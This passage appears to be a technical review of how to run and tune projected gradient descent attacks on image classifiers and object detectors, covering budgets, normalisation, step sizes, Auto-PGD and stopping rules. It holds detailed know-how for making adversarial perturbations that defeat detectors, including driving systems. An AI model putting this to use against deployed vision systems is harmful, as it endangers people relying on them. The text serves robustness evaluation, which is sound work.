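The projection has to happen after every step. If an attacker ran 20 steps freely and clipped only at the end, most of the gradients would come from images far outside the ball. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, which studies attacks with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, adds that clipping a finished perturbation discards part of it without letting the attack make other changes instead.

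Clipping at every step has a drawback for optimisers with momentum, which reuse earlier gradients. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that clipping unexpectedly changes the input to the optimiser's next iteration. One of its alternatives is to write each pixel value, on a 0 to 1 scale, as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w, which keeps the value in range for any w. The basic PGD loop has no momentum, so it doesn't need this.

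### Where detector code goes wrong

CIFAR-10 classifiers usually take images at their original size, but a detector's program typically resizes a photograph, pads it with grey or black borders and normalises each colour channel. An attacker can define the epsilon-ball before or after any of these steps, and a budget of 8 allows different perturbations depending on where the ball is defined.

Most detectors normalise each colour channel by subtracting a mean μ and dividing by a standard deviation σ. The mean cancels out in a perturbation, so only σ rescales the budget and step size. With σ = 58.4, a budget of 8 becomes 8 / 58.4, or about 0.137, and a step of 2 becomes about 0.034. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of image models for financial data, defines its budgets in raw pixels and converts the budget and step size this way. Zhang and Wang only subtract the mean,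 so their budget of 8 needs no conversion.

Forgetting to convert ε to normalised units can make an attack far too weak or far too strong. If the program clips the normalised perturbation at ±0.031, the usual decimal for 8/255, the true budget is 0.031 × 58.4, or 1.8 pixel units, and the detector looks much more robust than it is. If it clips at ±8, the true budget is 467 pixel units, which is more than the whole 0 to 255 range. With a mean of 123.7, clipping the normalised image to the range from 0 to 1 raises every pixel value below 124 to 124 and lowers every value above 182 to 182, and a detector will do badly on that image even without an attack. The simplest way to avoid all three errors is to store δ in pixel units and make normalisation the first operation inside the network, so that the backward pass accounts for the scale.

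A common setting for Faster R-CNN enlarges a photograph until its shorter side is 800 pixels, unless the longer side would then exceed 1333. Perturbing the enlarged image directly is a fair test of the network, but a real attacker would usually have to supply a file at the original size. Shrinking the image to that size averages neighbouring pixel values, so an increase of 8 in one and a decrease of 8 in its neighbour would cancel out.

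Winter and colleagues measured the effect of resizing on AFOG, an attack designed for transformer detectors. DETR scored 80.3% mAP on clean PASCAL VOC images and 13.2% on images that AFOG had attacked at the detector's input size, with an L∞ limit of 30. Resizing the attacked images back to their original dimensions raised mAP to 66.6%, so they left AFOG out of their benchmark. This result covers only one attack on one detector, but resizing reversed most of the drop even though the limit was almost four times the usual 8.

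To test the whole system, an attacker can keep δ at the original image size and resize x + δ inside the loop. Ordinary interpolation is differentiable, so the backward pass can reach the original pixels.

Some detectors take square inputs and fill the unused area with grey, which is called letterboxing. A 1242-by-375-pixel driving photograph, scaled to fit a 640-by-640 input, covers only about 30% of it. Without a restriction, PGD also perturbs the grey area, which isn't part of the photograph. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacks driving systems by making the detector output many false boxes, which slows down the program that tracks objects between frames. After each step, it clips δ to ±8/255, sets it to zero on the padding, and then clips the perturbed image to the valid range. It excludes the padding because an attacker who interferes with a real camera can't control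 it.

Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers, so saving an adversarial image can mean rounding it. Steps of exactly 2 from a clean image land on whole numbers, but a random start or an L2 projection generally doesn't. The step Chow and colleagues use in TOG doesn't either, because 0.008 on a 0 to 1 scale is 2.04 pixel units. *DMS* (2024) notes that rounding can undo an attack, and uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) also makes this choice part of the attack. If each of n values can be rounded up or down, there are 2ⁿ possible images, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives only one of them.

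With an L∞ budget of 8, ordinary rounding moves each value by at most half a unit, so it should do little damage. Rounding does more harm to small steps in an L2 ball. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) considers attacks that round the image in every iteration, and warns that rounding is likely to erase a small update completely and waste the iteration. On an 800-by-1333 image, an L2 step of length 1 on a 0 to 1 scale, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.14 pixel units, and rounding removes all of it. It is safer to keep fractional values during the loop, round once at the end and run the detector again on the saved file. The file format also matters, because Winter and colleagues note that JPEG compression alone can weaken a perturbation.

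### What ε = 8 allows on a large image

An L∞ budget limits each value separately, so the total change it allows grows with the image. The largest L2 norm in the ball belongs to a perturbation that changes all n values by the full ε:

‖δ‖₂ = √(n · ε²) = ε · √n

On a 0 to 1 scale, this gives:

| Input size | Pixel values | Largest L2 norm, ε = 4/255 | Largest L2 norm, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
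| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 224 × 224 (typical ImageNet classifier) | 150,528 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| 300 × 300 (small SSD) | 270,000 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| 800 × 1333 (typical Faster R-CNN) | 3,199,200 | 28.1 | 56.1 |

At the same ε, a perturbation of the detector's input in the last row can have more than four times the Euclidean length of one applied to the ImageNet classifier's input. In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, the effect of a perturbation grows with the number of input values, which is 21 times as large for the detector. That factor probably overstates the attacker's advantage, because a detector's decision about one small object depends mostly on the pixels around it. Robustness at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 is nevertheless weak evidence of robustness at ε = 8 on street photographs.

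Setting an L2 budget of 56 to match would cause a different problem. Since 56² is about 3,100, an attacker could change 3,100 values from black to white and leave the rest alone, which is enough to repaint a 32-by-32 patch in all three colours. COCO classes objects below that size as small, so the attacker could paint over a distant pedestrian. An L∞ budget of 8 rules this out, which is a good reason to prefer it for attacks that should be hard to see.

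Another way to describe the size of a perturbation is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which engineers also use to judge image compression. It compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per value:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

If every value changes by 8, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 64), or about 30.1 decibels. Zhang and Wang also give a figure of about 30 for their budget of 8. This is the minimum PSNR for that budget, because the MSE falls if some values change by less than 8. A uniformly random perturbation within the budget has an MSE of about 21 and a PSNR of about 34.8. Halving the budget to 4 raises the minimum by 6 decibels, to 36.1. Unlike the L2 norm, PSNR doesn't grow with the size of the image, so it is easier to compare between detectors. But it is based on an average, so a faint change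 everywhere and a strong one in a corner can have the same PSNR.

### The limits that researchers use

A budget of 8 pixel units is common on PASCAL VOC. On COCO, Li and colleagues halved it to 4, following common practice for attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Chow and colleagues use 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale, which is 7.9 pixel units, effectively 8. Gu and colleagues use 8/255 as their main budget and also test 4, 16 and 32. A COCO result at 4 and a PASCAL VOC result at 8 therefore differ in budget as well as dataset.

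L2 budgets are harder to interpret than L∞ budgets because their meaning depends on both the pixel scale and the image size. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) attacks detectors with L∞ budgets of 2, 4 and 8, and with L2 budgets of 10, 20 and 30 to check that its findings don't depend on the shape of the ball. If the L2 budgets assume a 0 to 1 scale and a 640-by-640 input, as is usual for the YOLO family, they correspond to changes of about 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9 on the 0 to 255 scale when spread evenly over the image. Gu and colleagues similarly note that the average L2 norm of about 0.021 reported for an earlier attack on trackers can't be compared directly with their own 0.031, because the two numbers measure different things.

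Attacks differ in how they define ε. Winter and colleagues compared the published definitions and found that EBAD, an attack that changes class labels, uses ε as a strict L∞ limit on the final image, while CAA, another relabelling attack, uses it to limit only the change in each iteration. With ε set to 10, CAA's final images had an average L∞ norm of 43.5. OSFD, which distorts a detector's internal features, produced an L∞ norm of 7 with ε set to 5. The measured norm of the final images, where it is reported, is therefore a better basis for comparing published results.

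Some attacks have no epsilon-ball. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, change only the pixels inside detected boxes, in proportion to the gradient rather than its sign, and never project. The loop can instead stop once the distortion reaches a chosen level. Distortion here is 1 minus the normalised cross-correlation, which measures how closely the pixel values of two images rise and fall together. They argue that L∞ measures each pixel separately and so misses the effect of a change on neighbouring pixels and on the overall pattern, and that MSE and PSNR don't match human vision well.

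Their own measure misses uniform changes in brightness, though. Normalised cross-correlation subtracts each image's average brightness before comparing the images, so adding 50 to every pixel value gives a distortion of zero (as long as no value reaches 255), while the L∞ norm is 50. Because the attack has no fixed limit, it measures how much distortion a given success rate needs, whereas PGD measures how much accuracy a detector loses at a given ε.

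### Is ε enough to judge the cost of an attack?

Winter and colleagues argue that it isn't. For each attack in their benchmark they measured the difference between the clean and the final images in four ways. Besides L∞ and L2, they used SSIM, which compares local structure, brightness and contrast, and LPIPS, which feeds both images to a classification network and measures the distance between its internal activations. A higher LPIPS score means a more visible change. These are the averages on PASCAL VOC, with pixel values from 0 to 255:

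| Attack and its setting | L∞ | L2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| OSFD on Faster R-CNN, ε = 5 | 7.0 | 7,708 | 0.17 |
| OSFD on YOLOv3, ε = 5 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges, ε = 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50.0 | 20,282 | 0.62 |

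Phantom Sponges adds one fixed pattern to every image to create false boxes, and its ε controls the L2 norm. L∞ is a poor guide to visibility when comparing attacks. CAA at ε = 10 has a higher L∞ norm than EBAD at ε = 30 but a third of EBAD's LPIPS score. Ranking the attacks by L2 gives the same order as ranking them by LPIPS, except that Phantom Sponges and CAA at ε = 30 are swapped. SSIM gives the same order as LPIPS. Winter and colleagues conclude that LPIPS is the best measure of visibility, and suggest that L2 might be a better constraint than L∞.

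The most striking example, OSFD, is weaker than it looks. It has the lowest L∞ norm in the table, yet its LPIPS score on YOLOv3 is nearly double that of EBAD at ε = 10. But PASCAL VOC photographs are at most 500 pixels on a side, so they have at most 750,000 values, and a perturbation within ±7 can't have an L2 norm above 7 × √750,000, or about 6,060. Both OSFD rows exceed that limit. The benchmark probably measured OSFD's L∞ norm at the size where the attack ran, then resized the images to their original dimensions before calculating L2, SSIM and LPIPS. Resizing an image and then restoring its original size blurs it even without an attack, so some of OSFD's LPIPS score probably comes from the resizing. The comparison between CAA and EBAD doesn't have this problem.

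LPIPS also has limits as a measure of visibility. Winter and colleagues could hardly see perturbations with an average score below 0.2 and saw artefacts above 0.3, but they say that finding a proper threshold would need a separate study. Scores also vary a lot between images. CAA at ε = 30 averages 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the same setting can be nearly invisible on one photograph and obvious on another.

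Gu and colleagues chose an L∞ bound, ε, because it limits the worst-case change to every pixel value and is the convention in robustness research. Its projection is exact and takes one line of code, whereas the nearest image with a given LPIPS score has no such formula, and the score itself depends on another neural network. Within a single attack, LPIPS also rises with ε, as expected. EBAD's score is 0.11 at ε = 10, 0.40 at ε = 30 and 0.62 at ε = 50.

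For a developer who runs the same PGD attack on several detectors, ε is a sufficient measure of perturbation size if it is reported with its scale and the image size at which it applies. Comparing different attacks also requires L2 or LPIPS, calculated on the final images at their original size.

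## How large each step should be

The budget ε limits how far PGD can move each pixel value in total, and the step size α limits how far it can move the value in one iteration. Researchers have tested defended detectors with steps as large as ε and as small as a tenth of it. In one case, changing only the step size made a seemingly strong defence fail.

### What the sign ignores

PGD moves every pixel value by α in the direction set by the sign of its gradient, whatever the gradient's size. Multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant leaves every sign unchanged, so PGD produces the same image. It therefore doesn't matter whether a program sums the loss over all the candidate boxes or averages it.

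Changing the relative weights of the loss terms can reverse the step at a pixel value where the class and box gradients have opposite signs, because the larger weighted gradient sets the direction. A detector's developer chooses these weights to make training go well, and an attacker who reuses the training loss uses the same weights. Two programs that both maximise "the detection loss" can produce different perturbations if only one averages the background candidates separately from the matched ones.

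The one exception to the rule about constants is a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Its sign is then also zero, so the pixel value doesn't change. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided its raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions. This rounding is a simple form of gradient masking, and it could also affect a detector with very confident scores.

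### How DAG and RAP scale their steps

DAG and RAP keep the proportions of the gradient and divide all of it by a single number. In DAG, that number is the largest gradient entry, ignoring its sign. In RAP, it is the L2 norm of the whole gradient. Here is what the three rules do to three pixel values, with each rule set to a size of 2 so that they are easy to compare:

| Rule | Gradient 0.8 | Gradient −0.2 | Gradient 0.02 |
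|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (PGD, TOG) | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Divide by the largest entry (DAG) | +2 | −0.5 | +0.05 |
| Divide by the L2 norm (RAP) | +1.94 | −0.48 | +0.05 |

Under all three rules, multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant doesn't change the step. This is useful for DAG, which drops each proposal from its summed loss once the detector misclassifies it. The raw gradient tends to shrink as proposals drop out, but the largest change to any pixel value per step stays the same. Xie and colleagues say they normalize the gradient for numerical stability.

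The best step rule depends on the shape of the ball. If the loss is roughly linear, the signed step in the table raises it by 2 × (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.02), or 2.04, and the DAG step raises it by only 1.70. Neither step changes any value by more than 2, so the signed step is the natural choice for an L∞ ball. But the signed step has an L2 length of 3.5 and the DAG step has one of 2.1, so the signed step raises the loss less per unit of L2 length. For L2 balls, Croce and Hein divide the gradient by its L2 norm, as RAP does.

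Neither DAG nor RAP has an epsilon-ball, so the step size also affects the size of the final perturbation. Each DAG step changes one pixel value by 0.5 units and the others by less. DAG takes at most 150 steps and clips the result only to the range from 0 to 255. In theory a value could move by 75 units, but in the example Xie and colleagues show, the largest change is below 10.

RAP takes up to 210 steps, each with an L2 length of 30 pixel units, and stops early if the PSNR falls below 30 decibels. Even if all 210 steps pointed the same way, their combined length would be 6,300. On a 640-by-480 photograph, that is about 6.6 units per pixel value when spread evenly, and a PSNR of 30 decibels corresponds to about 8. The PSNR limit therefore can't stop the attack on a photograph of that size, and the total change is limited instead by the step size times the number of steps. Li, Tian and colleagues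 report that every attack ran for all 210 steps and ended above 30 decibels.

### Crossing the ball without overshooting

In PGD, the projection takes care of the budget, but α still has to satisfy two requirements that pull in opposite directions.

The steps together have to be long enough to cross the ball. T steps of size α can move a pixel value by at most T · α, so ten steps of ε/20 leave at least half the budget ε unused. When the ratio T · α / ε is 1, a value that starts from its clean setting can just reach the edge of the ball, provided that its gradient never changes sign. A value that first moves all the way to the wrong edge needs a ratio of 3, because it travels ε to that edge and another 2ε to the opposite one.

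Chow and colleagues run TOG with ε = 0.031, α = 0.008 and T = 10, starting from the clean image. The total step length is 0.08, about 2.6 times ε. A pixel value can reach the upper edge in four steps, and the remaining six can bring it down to 0.017 below its clean value, a little over halfway to the lower edge. With 20 steps of ε/4, the total is 5 times ε. A value can reach one edge after 4 steps and the opposite one after 12, which leaves 8 steps for fine adjustments.

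The steps also have to be small enough. If the attack starts from the clean image with α = ε, each value can only be at −ε, 0 or +ε. With α = ε/4, it can take nine values. Very bright and very dark pixels can differ, because the image range cuts their interval short. Suppose ε is 8 and the loss is highest when a value has moved up by 5. With steps of 8, the value goes to 8, 0, 8, 0 and never gets closer than 3 to the peak. With steps of 2, it goes to 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 and stays within 1 of the peak once it reaches 4. In both cases the value ends up alternating between two numbers, and a program can check for this to save time.

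Large steps make the attack less effective when millions of values move at once, because the gradient describes how the loss behaves close to the current image. A first step of α = ε is FGSM, and every later step can move many values by ε again, so the image repeatedly ends up far from where the program computed the gradient.

Ever smaller steps don't help either, at least on classifiers. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 iterations of PGD, with the momentum term described below, at seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except when the steps were extremely small, and those runs did not end with better results. Even at ε/100, 1,000 steps could travel up to 10ε in total, which is enough to cross the ball.

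### Four step sizes on detectors

Three defences for detectors had faced only mild attacks before Li, Chen and Hu tested them again. The original evaluations used FGSM and PGD with α = ε. Li, Chen and Hu instead took the idea of a smaller step from Croce and Hein's work on classifiers, and compared four step sizes on detectors. Their attacks ran for 20 steps, which gives these figures for a budget of 8 and a start from the clean image:

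| Step size α | In pixel units | Possible values per pixel value | Steps to reach the edge | T · α / ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 0.8 | 21 | 10 | 2 |
| ε/4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| ε/2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| ε | 8 | 3 | 1 | 20 |

Li, Chen and Hu report that steps of ε/4 made the strongest attack, but they give no AP for the other three sizes, so the margin is unknown. Their result is for 20 steps. At ε/10, the smallest size, those steps add up to only 2ε, too little for a value to recover from a full move in the wrong direction, so that attack might do as well with more steps. When Croce and Hein attacked classifiers with 100 steps and five starts, the results for ε/10 and ε/4 were usually within a few tenths of a point of each other.

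Even so, ε/4 is a sensible default step size for detectors. It performed best in the only direct comparison here, TOG's step size is within a few per cent of it, and 20 steps of that size add up to 5ε, well over the limit of ε.

### How AARD lost its robustness

The strongest evidence that step size matters on detectors comes from AARD, a defence that Dong, Wei and Lin published in 2022. AARD adds a discriminator, a small network that classifies images as clean or attacked, and combines standard and adversarial training for different parts of the detector. In principle this avoids the large drop in accuracy on clean images that adversarial training usually causes.

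According to Li, Chen and Hu, the original paper claimed an AP50 of 41.5 under the classification-loss attack. They attacked the released model with the released code, kept the budget at 8, and changed only the PGD step size. These are the AP50 scores on the PASCAL VOC test set, with SSD as the detector:

| SSD | Clean images | Classification loss | Localisation loss | Class-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
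| Undefended | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The defended detector scored 0.7 instead of 41.5, which put it below the undefended detector. It also scored slightly lower than the undefended one under the other two attacks.

Li, Chen and Hu found that the defence's discriminator worked only on large perturbations and that several small updates easily got past it. A step of ε would hide this because it allows only three possible changes to each pixel value: −8, 0 or 8. After the first step, nearly every value has moved by the full 8 units. Later steps can return a change to zero but can't leave it at 2 or 4. The attack therefore never tries an image with small changes, and the discriminator receives only the kind of image it handles well.

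With steps of 2, the second gradient is computed on an image in which no value has changed by more than 2. The discriminator presumably still classifies this image as clean, so the attack gets its gradient from a detector that behaves almost like the undefended one. The gradient also passes through the discriminator, so later steps can keep fooling it as the perturbation grows. Both attacks are limited to the same ball, which contains the image that broke the defence.

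AARD's results on clean images were a warning sign. It lost only 0.8 points of clean AP50, while an SSD with ordinary adversarial training lost 21.4. Yet AARD's claimed AP50 under the same classification-loss attack was about twice the SSD's 20.7.

The new test had less effect on the other two defences, the training methods of Zhang and Wang and of Chen and colleagues. They scored 19.6 and 21.0 under the classification-loss attack, so they kept some real robustness, but neither was much better than ordinary adversarial training.

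### Random starts and momentum

TOG, DAG and RAP all begin at the clean image. Many PGD attacks on classifiers instead begin at a random point in the ball and compute the first gradient there. A tester can also run the attack from several random points and keep the most damaging result.

A random start also frees the values from the nine-point grid, but only until the projection first clips them. Suppose ε is 8, α is 2 and a value starts at 3.3. It can move to 5.3 and 7.3, and then the projection puts it at 8. From there it can only move to 6, 4, 2 and so on, which are all on the grid. The lasting effect of the random start is that the image reaches those values by a different route.

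The gains on classifiers vary, and the earlier MNIST result, where 20 random starts lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, is at the high end. Doldo and colleagues let PGD jump to a new random point whenever it began to repeat itself, up to a total of 500 iterations per image. The jumps lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes).

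Choosing which start to keep is harder with a detector than with a classifier, where the tester can keep any start that produces a wrong label. One start may hide the dog and another the two cars, and AP can't be used to decide which is worse for a single image. The tester can keep the start with the highest loss, but the loss is only a proxy for missed objects.

Momentum changes the steps themselves. Croce and Hein combine each signed step with part of the previous movement:

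z = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

Here xₜ is the attacked image after t steps, and z is where plain PGD would go next. Momentum shortens a step that reverses direction but not one that continues in the same direction. If a value has just moved from 4 to 6 and the gradient now points down, plain PGD with α = 2 returns it to 4, while PGD with momentum moves it to 6 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 5. If the gradient still points up, both methods move it to 8.

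Momentum helps most when the steps are too large. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it lowered robust accuracy from 46.46% to 44.99% with steps of 2ε, but only from 44.83% to 44.81% with steps of ε/4. An attacker with a reasonable step size will probably gain little from it.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein argue that a fixed step size is inherently flawed because it doesn't guarantee convergence even on simple problems, doesn't depend on how many iterations the attacker can run, and stays the same whether the loss is rising or stuck. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps to explore the ball and halves the step size when progress stalls. The attacker chooses only the number of iterations.

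The first step size is 2ε, large enough to take a value from one edge of the ball to the other. The algorithm also uses the momentum rule above, and it remembers the image with the highest loss so far. It reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which become more frequent as the attack goes on. In a run of 100 iterations, they come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

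- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

The second condition catches runs in which the loss often rises but only because it keeps falling back, as when the image moves in a cycle. After each halving of the step size, the attack continues from the best image found so far.

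Each Auto-PGD iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, as in PGD. Auto-PGD needs only a loss value and a gradient, so an attacker could run it on a detector. Li, Chen and Hu decided against AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD, because it is slow on detectors and some of its parts are specific to classification. They adopted the fixed step of ε/4 instead.

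### Does an adaptive step beat a fixed one?

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers trained to resist L∞ attacks. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and five starts. With the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability), Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 classifiers. With two other losses, it did so on 37 and 35.

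The average gain was small. The best fixed version overall, ε/4 with momentum, left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. With the other two losses, the gains were about 1.0 and 1.9 points. Individual classifiers varied much more, as these examples of PGD without momentum show:

| Classifier, dataset and budget | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
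| Mądry and colleagues' network, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 44.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet, 4/255 | 31.5% | 31.4% | 34.0% | 30.9% |
| Ensemble of three small networks, CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 7.3% | 6.0% | 17.2% | 3.5% |
| Network trained with feature scattering, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 67.4% | 66.8% | 57.3% | 62.0% |

The largest step gives the weakest attack on the first three, but on the last it gives the strongest by nearly 10 points and also beats Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein suspect that defences like this one distort the loss so badly that following the gradient closely doesn't help, and that a huge step works better because it acts like a partly informed random search. Even 57.3% greatly overestimated this network's robustness, since the full AutoAttack set cut its accuracy to 36.6%. No single step size is safe for testing an unfamiliar defence, because it took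 a small step to expose AARD and a large one to expose this classifier.

Doldo and colleagues dispute that adaptive steps are better. They attacked seven CIFAR classifiers with a budget of 8/255, comparing Auto-PGD with plain PGD at a fixed step of ε/4 and allowing each up to 500 iterations per image. The fixed step was the stronger attack on five classifiers, leaving robust accuracy 7.3 to 11.5 points lower than Auto-PGD on four of them and 0.2 points lower on the fifth. Auto-PGD was stronger on the other two, by 0.5 and 1.2 points. They conclude that PGD with a fixed step is often the more powerful attack, and note that Croce and Hein used a weak setup for plain PGD in their comparison, restarting it every 100 iterations even if it was still making progress.

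One classifier, which Carmon and others trained in 2019, appears in both papers. The results for the same network, dataset and budget are hard to reconcile:

| Robust accuracy of the Carmon network | Fixed step of ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 61.86% | 61.47% |
| Doldo and colleagues | 62.02% | 69.35% |

The fixed-step figures nearly agree, which suggests that both teams tested the same thing, but the Auto-PGD figures differ by almost 8 points. The lower figure is the better estimate, because Croce and Hein's run fooled the model on many images that the later run missed. Doldo and colleagues say that they used the AutoAttack implementation, so the reason for the gap is unclear. The gap makes their four large differences poor evidence against Auto-PGD. Their other three differences, of about a point or less in either direction, fit with Croce and Hein's small average gain.

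Both teams tested only classifiers. Attacks on detectors often run for only 10 or 20 steps because each step takes a lot of computation, which would give Auto-PGD little time to reduce its step size. In a run of 20, the checkpoints come after steps 5, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 19 and 20, so the step size can't fall from 2ε to ε/4 before step 13. Auto-PGD may still work well in short runs, since Croce and Hein found that it reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum even with 25 iterations. The loss of a two-stage detector can also jump when the attacked image produces different proposals, which would make the count of successful steps used in the first condition less reliable.

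As a first attack on a detector, 20 steps of ε/4 are currently better supported than any adaptive scheme. A defence may happen to resist that step size in particular, so it is worth attacking the whole test set again with at least 50 steps of ε/10, which keeps the total step length at 5ε or more, and once more with steps of 2ε, then reporting the lowest AP of the three attacks.

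## When the loop should stop

A PGD loop can end after a fixed number of steps T, when the attacked image passes a success test, or when further steps can only produce images the loop has already tried. A success test saves a lot of computation when attacking a classifier, but on a detector it can end the attack while the detector still finds most of the objects.

An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the label changes. More steps can't improve the result, because robust accuracy only counts images as right or wrong. Doldo and colleagues found that success usually comes early. With steps of ε/4, an undefended ImageNet classifier gave a wrong label after a median of three steps. On twelve classifiers trained to resist attacks, the median was also two or three steps for the images on which PGD succeeded. The standard PGD code in three popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and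 ART) didn't check for success. With T = 1,000, that code runs 997 unnecessary steps on an image that is misclassified at step 3.

### What counts as success on a detector

Attackers want different changes to the list of boxes a detector returns. "Understanding Object Detection Through an Adversarial Lens" (Chow et al.) defines a success rate for each of TOG's three targeted goals. Each rate covers a whole test set, but a loop can check the conditions it uses on one image. The tester picks an IoU threshold t, such as 0.5, above which two boxes count as the same object.

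| Goal | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Vanishing | No box on the attacked image has an IoU of t or more with the object's box on the clean image |
| Fabrication | The attacked image has more boxes than the clean one |
| Mislabelling | A box with the chosen wrong class has an IoU of t or more with the object's clean box |
| Untargeted | The output is wrong in any way |

The vanishing and mislabelling conditions apply to single objects, so the stopping rule must also specify how many objects have to meet them. The strictest rule stops the loop only when every object does.

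Each condition has gaps. The vanishing condition ignores classes, so it isn't met when an attack turns every dog into a cat without moving the boxes. The fabrication condition only counts boxes. If an attack removes three of five correct boxes and adds three false ones elsewhere, the total is still five and the condition isn't met, although most of the output is now wrong. One extra box is enough to meet it, so the loop would stop too early for an attacker who wants hundreds.

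An attack can meet the mislabelling condition while the detector still reports the correct label. NMS usually runs separately for each class, so a "stop sign" box and an "umbrella" box can both survive in the same place. A stricter test would also require that no box of the original class covers the object.

All three targeted tests compare the attacked output with the detector's clean output, not with the true objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian on the clean image, that pedestrian's absence from the attacked output doesn't count toward the attack's success. If the detector reports a false car on the clean image, a vanishing attack has to remove that detection too.

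An attacker may also choose to stop once a certain share of the objects has disappeared. Pham and colleagues let the attacker set a target success rate, and their loop ends when it reaches the target, when no boxes remain, or when it runs out of iterations. If the success rate is the share of objects hidden and the target is 60%, a loop on an image with ten objects can end with four still detected. The universal version of TOG trains one perturbation to hide the objects in any image. In the earlier TOG report, Chow and colleagues allow this training to end once a chosen percentage of the objects in the training images has vanished.

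### DAG stops when its list of proposals is empty

DAG's success test covers a fixed list of proposals rather than the final boxes. As Xie and colleagues describe it, the attack runs like this:

1. Take the proposals on the clean image that fit a true object, and record the correct class of each.
2. Classify all of them on the current image. The active set contains those whose highest score still belongs to the correct class.
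3. If the active set is empty, or the loop has run for 150 iterations, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the gradient from the active proposals only, change the image and return to step 2.

DAG assigns each proposal a specific wrong class, but the stopping rule accepts any wrong class. If the assigned label for dogs is "bus", a dog proposal still leaves the active set when its top class becomes "cat". It can also return to the active set later, because step 2 checks the whole list in every iteration.

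The number of active proposals falls quickly in the early iterations. On PASCAL VOC, DAG took an average of 47 iterations for a Faster R-CNN with a small backbone and 41 for one with a larger backbone. Fewer than 1% of images still had active proposals at the iteration limit. DAG converges more slowly when it attacks more proposals.

The detector can still find objects after the active set is empty. The Faster R-CNN with the larger backbone still had an mAP of 5.9% after the attack, and the few images that reached the limit can't account for most of that. One likely reason is that the detector generates new proposals for the attacked image, which DAG has never tested. Another is that the correct class can still score high enough to be reported when it is no longer the top class. If a proposal for a dog scores 0.5 for "bus" and 0.4 for "dog", DAG treats it as finished, but a detector that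 reports every class above a low threshold still returns a dog box at 0.4.

### TOG checks the final boxes

TOG, the attack described by Chow and colleagues, decides when to stop by checking the detections that a user would see. It starts from the clean image and runs the detector on the current image at every iteration. If the detections meet the attacker's goal, or the loop has reached its limit of ten steps, the attack returns the current image. Otherwise it takes one PGD step and checks again.

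This test avoids DAG's problem with new proposals because it uses whichever boxes survive the confidence threshold and NMS. When one forward pass can supply both the boxes and the loss for the next gradient, the test adds at most one forward pass to the whole attack, on the final image. Some detection programs return only losses in training mode and only boxes in test mode, so with those the test needs a second forward pass at every step.

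A vanishing attack reaches its goal when the detector returns no boxes. For fabrication, the TOG report describes the goal as a large number of false objects but gives no threshold, so a tester has to choose one or skip the stopping test and run all ten steps.

Chow and colleagues timed TOG, DAG and RAP on the same Faster R-CNN in the later paper:

| Attack on Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | Seconds per image | mAP after the attack | Largest change to a pixel value (out of 255) |
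|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 67.4% | 0 |
| TOG (untargeted) | 1.68 | 2.6% | 7.9 |
| RAP | 4.04 | 4.8% | 20.9 |
| DAG | 7.99 | 3.6% | 6.1 |

They attribute the difference in time to the number of iterations, which was 10 for TOG and more than 30 for the other two. But DAG's perturbations were much less visible, with an L2 norm, averaged over the whole image, about a thirtieth of TOG's.

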